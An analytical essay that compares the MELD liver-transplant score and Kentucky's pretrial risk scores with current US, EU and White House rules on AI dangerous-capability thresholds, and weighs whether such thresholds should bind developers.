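According to *The Impact of the MELD Score on Liver Transplant Allocation and Results*, doctors introduced the formula, MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), in 2000 to predict three-month survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the liver's veins. A 2001 study validated it for patients with end-stage liver disease, and the United States began using it to allocate livers a year later.

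The original version needs three blood tests. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises when the liver can't clear waste, and the INR rises when blood is slow to clot.

MELD = 10 × (0.957 × ln creatinine + 0.378 × ln bilirubin + 1.120 × ln INR + 0.643)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and any test value below 1 counts as 1, so the lowest possible score is 6. The highest is 40. A patient with a creatinine of 2.0, a bilirubin of 5.0 and an INR of 1.8 scores 25.7, which rounds to 26. If the creatinine then rises to 3.0, the score becomes 30, and the patient moves ahead of everyone who scores 27 to 29.

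The previous score relied partly on doctors' judgment of two symptoms, fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure. Dogan and Gurakar (2015) report in *Liver Transplantation Update* that this left the score open to manipulation and led to inappropriate use of organs. Priority also depended on time on the waiting list, which is a poor predictor of how soon a patient will die.

Under MELD, livers went to sicker patients than before, but their early survival after the operation stayed the same, according to *The Impact of the Introduction of MELD*, a study of the waiting list in São Paulo. The same study puts the fall in American waiting-list mortality at 3.5%. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports larger falls in Europe. At one center, waiting-list mortality dropped from 18% in the year before MELD to 10% in the year after. In the countries that share organs through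 Eurotransplant, one-year waiting-list mortality fell from 20% in 2002–2005 to 10% in 2007.

These comparisons have no control group, so other changes in care may explain part of the improvement. A longer study from Germany, *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival*, did not find a significant fall in waiting-list deaths. At the center it covered, five-year survival after transplantation fell from 79.9% for patients transplanted in 2005 to 60.3% for those transplanted in 2012. Donated organs were becoming scarcer, and patients were sicker by the time they got one.

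The German result points to a limit of MELD, which estimates how likely a patient is to die without a transplant but not how much the patient would gain from one. A hospital that follows the ranking perfectly may give a liver to someone too ill to benefit for long. Since 2018, Britain has tried to address this by ranking most patients with a transplant benefit score that accounts for both the recipient and the donor.

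### How judgment came back

MELD also underestimates the danger to some patients. Someone with liver cancer may have nearly normal blood tests while the tumor grows past the point where a transplant could cure it. American transplant centers can therefore apply for exception points, which raise a patient's priority above the level set by their blood tests. *T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma Exception Policies That Prolong Waiting Time* (Durkin, Kaplan and Bittermann, 2020) reports that 20% to 25% of transplant recipients get such points for liver cancer alone.

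Some countries turned this judgment into another rule. In Brazil, a patient whose liver cancer is within set limits gets a score of 20 whatever the blood tests show, as *Indication for Liver Transplantation Due to Hepatocellular Carcinoma* explains. The score rises to 24 after three months and 29 after six. The patient in the example above, who scored 26, would rank ahead of a newly listed cancer patient but behind one who had waited six months.

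These numbers are hard to set fairly because every patient who moves up pushes others down. *Fair is fair* reports that exception points steadily raised the median score needed for a transplant and that cancer patients with exceptions did better than other patients. A study of almost 79,000 patients found the highest share of exceptions in the regions where livers were least scarce, the opposite of what some people had suspected. Competition for organs is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that centers asked for exceptions.

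One remedy is to set exception scores relative to other patients' scores. *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3*, a Canadian study, found that a policy of placing cancer patients three points below the median score at transplant reduced deaths among waiting patients without cancer. Other exceptions still depend on local opinion. Ontario is the only Canadian province with specific criteria for awarding points for unbearable itching, according to *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation*.

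The United States has also changed the formula, adding blood sodium in 2016 and albumin and the patient's sex in 2023. It added sex partly because women tend to have lower creatinine than men with equally poor kidney function. Doctors still use judgment in this system, mostly to write rules for groups of patients or to argue for an exception, and seldom to choose between two people on the list.

### Bail in Kentucky

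After an arrest, a judge decides what the defendant must do to leave jail before trial, such as paying money bail. Kentucky judges had access to a score that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. From June 2011, state policy required them to consider the score and recommended against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson published the first study of this change in 2018. She found that judges substantially changed the bail they set, but the number of people released rose only a little. Many defendants who no longer had to pay would probably have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and new offenses also increased somewhat. Judges gradually returned to their old habits, and by the start of 2016 more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020).

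The policy required judges to look at the score and recommended what to do about it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the effects of these two changes using cases from 2011 to 2013. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the recommendation had not changed.

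Part of that rise might have come from judges who had never looked at the score before. To estimate how often judges had already been using it, Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. If judges treat defendants on either side of that line differently, they must be using the label. Comparing that difference before and after the policy suggested that judges had already been using the label in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off for high risk.

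The recommendation affected decisions even when the score added almost no information. Among people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can share the blame with whoever designed it if that person commits a crime, instead of bearing it alone. The results fit this explanation well and are hard to reconcile with the idea that a recommendation works only by improving judges' predictions. They don't prove it, because judges may also have felt obliged to respect the state's wishes, or saved effort by accepting the default.

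The Intercept reports that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. It also reports that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. A category that is open to interpretation can therefore reintroduce the bias the score was supposed to limit.

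### When judges depart from the score

A judge's override might still be right, because the judge can learn things the score omits. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain.

The score influenced these judges, since release rates fell sharply where the recommendation switched to detention. But NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that they often overrode it, rejecting 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Overrides in this city therefore mostly made decisions more lenient, unlike those of the doctors who kept low-scoring chest-pain patients in hospital.

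A lenient judge will see more missed court dates than a strict one, even if both are equally good at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80 defendants who had the lowest scores.

This requires knowing what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. But courts in the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the change in misconduct from strict judges to lenient ones to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below a given score.

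On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. Results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes or used other methods of estimation, but all the estimates depend on extrapolating to defendants whom judges had detained.

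Better and worse judges overrode the score about equally often and for defendants who had similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Experience made no visible difference, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

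A court that banned overrides would have improved the decisions of most of these judges, but it would also have blocked the useful overrides of the best ones. To exempt the best judges, the court would have to identify them, which it could do only by tracking outcomes for years.

Public pressure was no substitute for a rule. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterward. This resembles what Theodore Porter would predict of officials who fear outside criticism. Misconduct hardly changed while the judges were following the recommendations more often.

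### Why one rule lasted

The liver rule has shaped allocation for more than two decades, while much of the Kentucky effect faded within five years. The most likely reason is that the liver formula's ranking applies by default, and a transplant center that disagrees has to apply for an exception and give grounds. Kentucky judges made a new decision in every case and faced no penalty for departing from the recommendation.

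Who produces the score also matters. In liver allocation, a laboratory measures creatinine, and anyone with the results can recalculate the score. For bail, Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people working in pretrial services and observed eight jurisdictions, found that the officers who administer the assessments can override them, as judges can. A judge may therefore receive a result that someone else has already adjusted. People who want to help a particular liver patient have less scope to alter the blood test results, so they press for exceptions instead.

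Outcomes are also easier to check in liver allocation than in court or forensic review decisions. Deaths on the waiting list can be observed whether or not doctors agreed with the patients' scores, and researchers used these deaths to find patients whom MELD ranked too low. A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial, and a forensic review board never learns what a patient it kept in hospital would have done if released.

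These are only two cases, and they also differ in a way that no rule could reproduce. Livers are scarce, so an undeserved exception harms other patients, whose doctors have a reason to object. Defendants in Kentucky were not competing for places, so no other defendant lost one when a judge ignored the score.

### What AI law requires

No American state tells AI developers what to do when a model gets a particular score. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has come closest to setting a pattern for other states. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how they choose safeguards based on the results, and how they review the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release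 a model. By the time of release, they must also publish summaries of their assessments and the results.

The act then makes the developer's own promises enforceable. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. But the company decides how strict the framework is, and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects a model to cross a threshold can therefore change the threshold. Precise promises are also riskier for developers than vague ones, because violations are easier to prove.

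California lawmakers considered stronger versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and an analysis by the California State Assembly called its successor, SB 53, "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. One draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final act does not. According to the California Legislature, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and made assessments of internally used models confidential.

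New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows nearly the same text. An amendment cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act sets one condition for release, which is that a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). That statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a bad test result can't block a release.

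Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds an audit requirement. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives people time to build the necessary expertise. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run. If the company promised only to consider the result, it would be much harder for the auditor to show that executives didn't.

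The European Union goes further toward regulating the decision. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk in advance, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and hold back a model if they find its risk unacceptable under criteria they write themselves. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

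The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

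| | Requires a test? | Requires published results? | Must the developer follow its own framework? | Does a score fix the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Risk assessment; developer chooses the tests | Summary, by release | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | Summary, by release | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Same | Summary, before release | Yes, with an annual audit | No |
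| EU code of practice | Yes, but with no common pass mark | Report to regulator; public summary in some cases | Yes, for companies that sign | No; developer's own finding of unacceptable risk does |
| White House accord deadlines | No | No | Not specified; outside auditor required | No |

The New York and Illinois acts are not yet in force, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The state laws may not last in their present form. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June, but it used export controls and cited no capability threshold.

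### Whether a threshold should bind

One argument for a binding threshold is that executives would otherwise judge their own product, and they have more to gain from a favorable reading than a bail judge does. Even most of the judges made worse decisions when they departed from the score. A law would also address Anthropic's main reason for giving up its commitment to pause, that less careful rivals would carry on, because every developer it covered would have to stop at the same point. Developers outside its reach would not.

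A rule could also help cautious people inside a company. Kentucky judges were more willing to release defendants when they could put some of the blame on a recommendation if a release went badly. An executive who delays a profitable model might similarly find it easier to defend the delay to investors if they could cite a legal threshold.

However, the rule would also give a company an official reason to release a model that scored just below the threshold, and staff with doubts would find it harder to be heard. OpenAI's testers already had this problem in 2025, when the company gave good metrics more weight than their unease about GPT-4o.

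The more basic objection is that dangerous-capability scores are not ready to determine decisions. Researchers had checked MELD against deaths within three months before anyone used it to allocate livers, and it was still inaccurate for cancer patients. Virology scores have not been checked against real outcomes in this way. If a regulator chose the wrong cut-off, the error might go undetected for years, and the first clear evidence of it could be a catastrophe.

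Developers also control the inputs in ways that transplant doctors do not. They usually choose the tools, run the test and grade the answers. Since changing the tools alone can cut a model's score by almost half, a company facing a legal limit could comply by picking tools that give a lower score. It might do so honestly, because testers have to stop looking for better setups at some point. A binding threshold would therefore need someone else to run the test, or at least choose how it is run.

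Lawmakers have been willing to use fixed numbers where the inputs are easier to verify. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure that doesn't directly measure danger but is hard to dispute once a company's records are open. Even that number may soon be outdated, and the act requires a state department to reconsider every year, beginning by January 2027, whether its definitions still cover the right models and companies. A capability threshold would need revising at least as often, and someone would have to decide what happens to models released under the old threshold.
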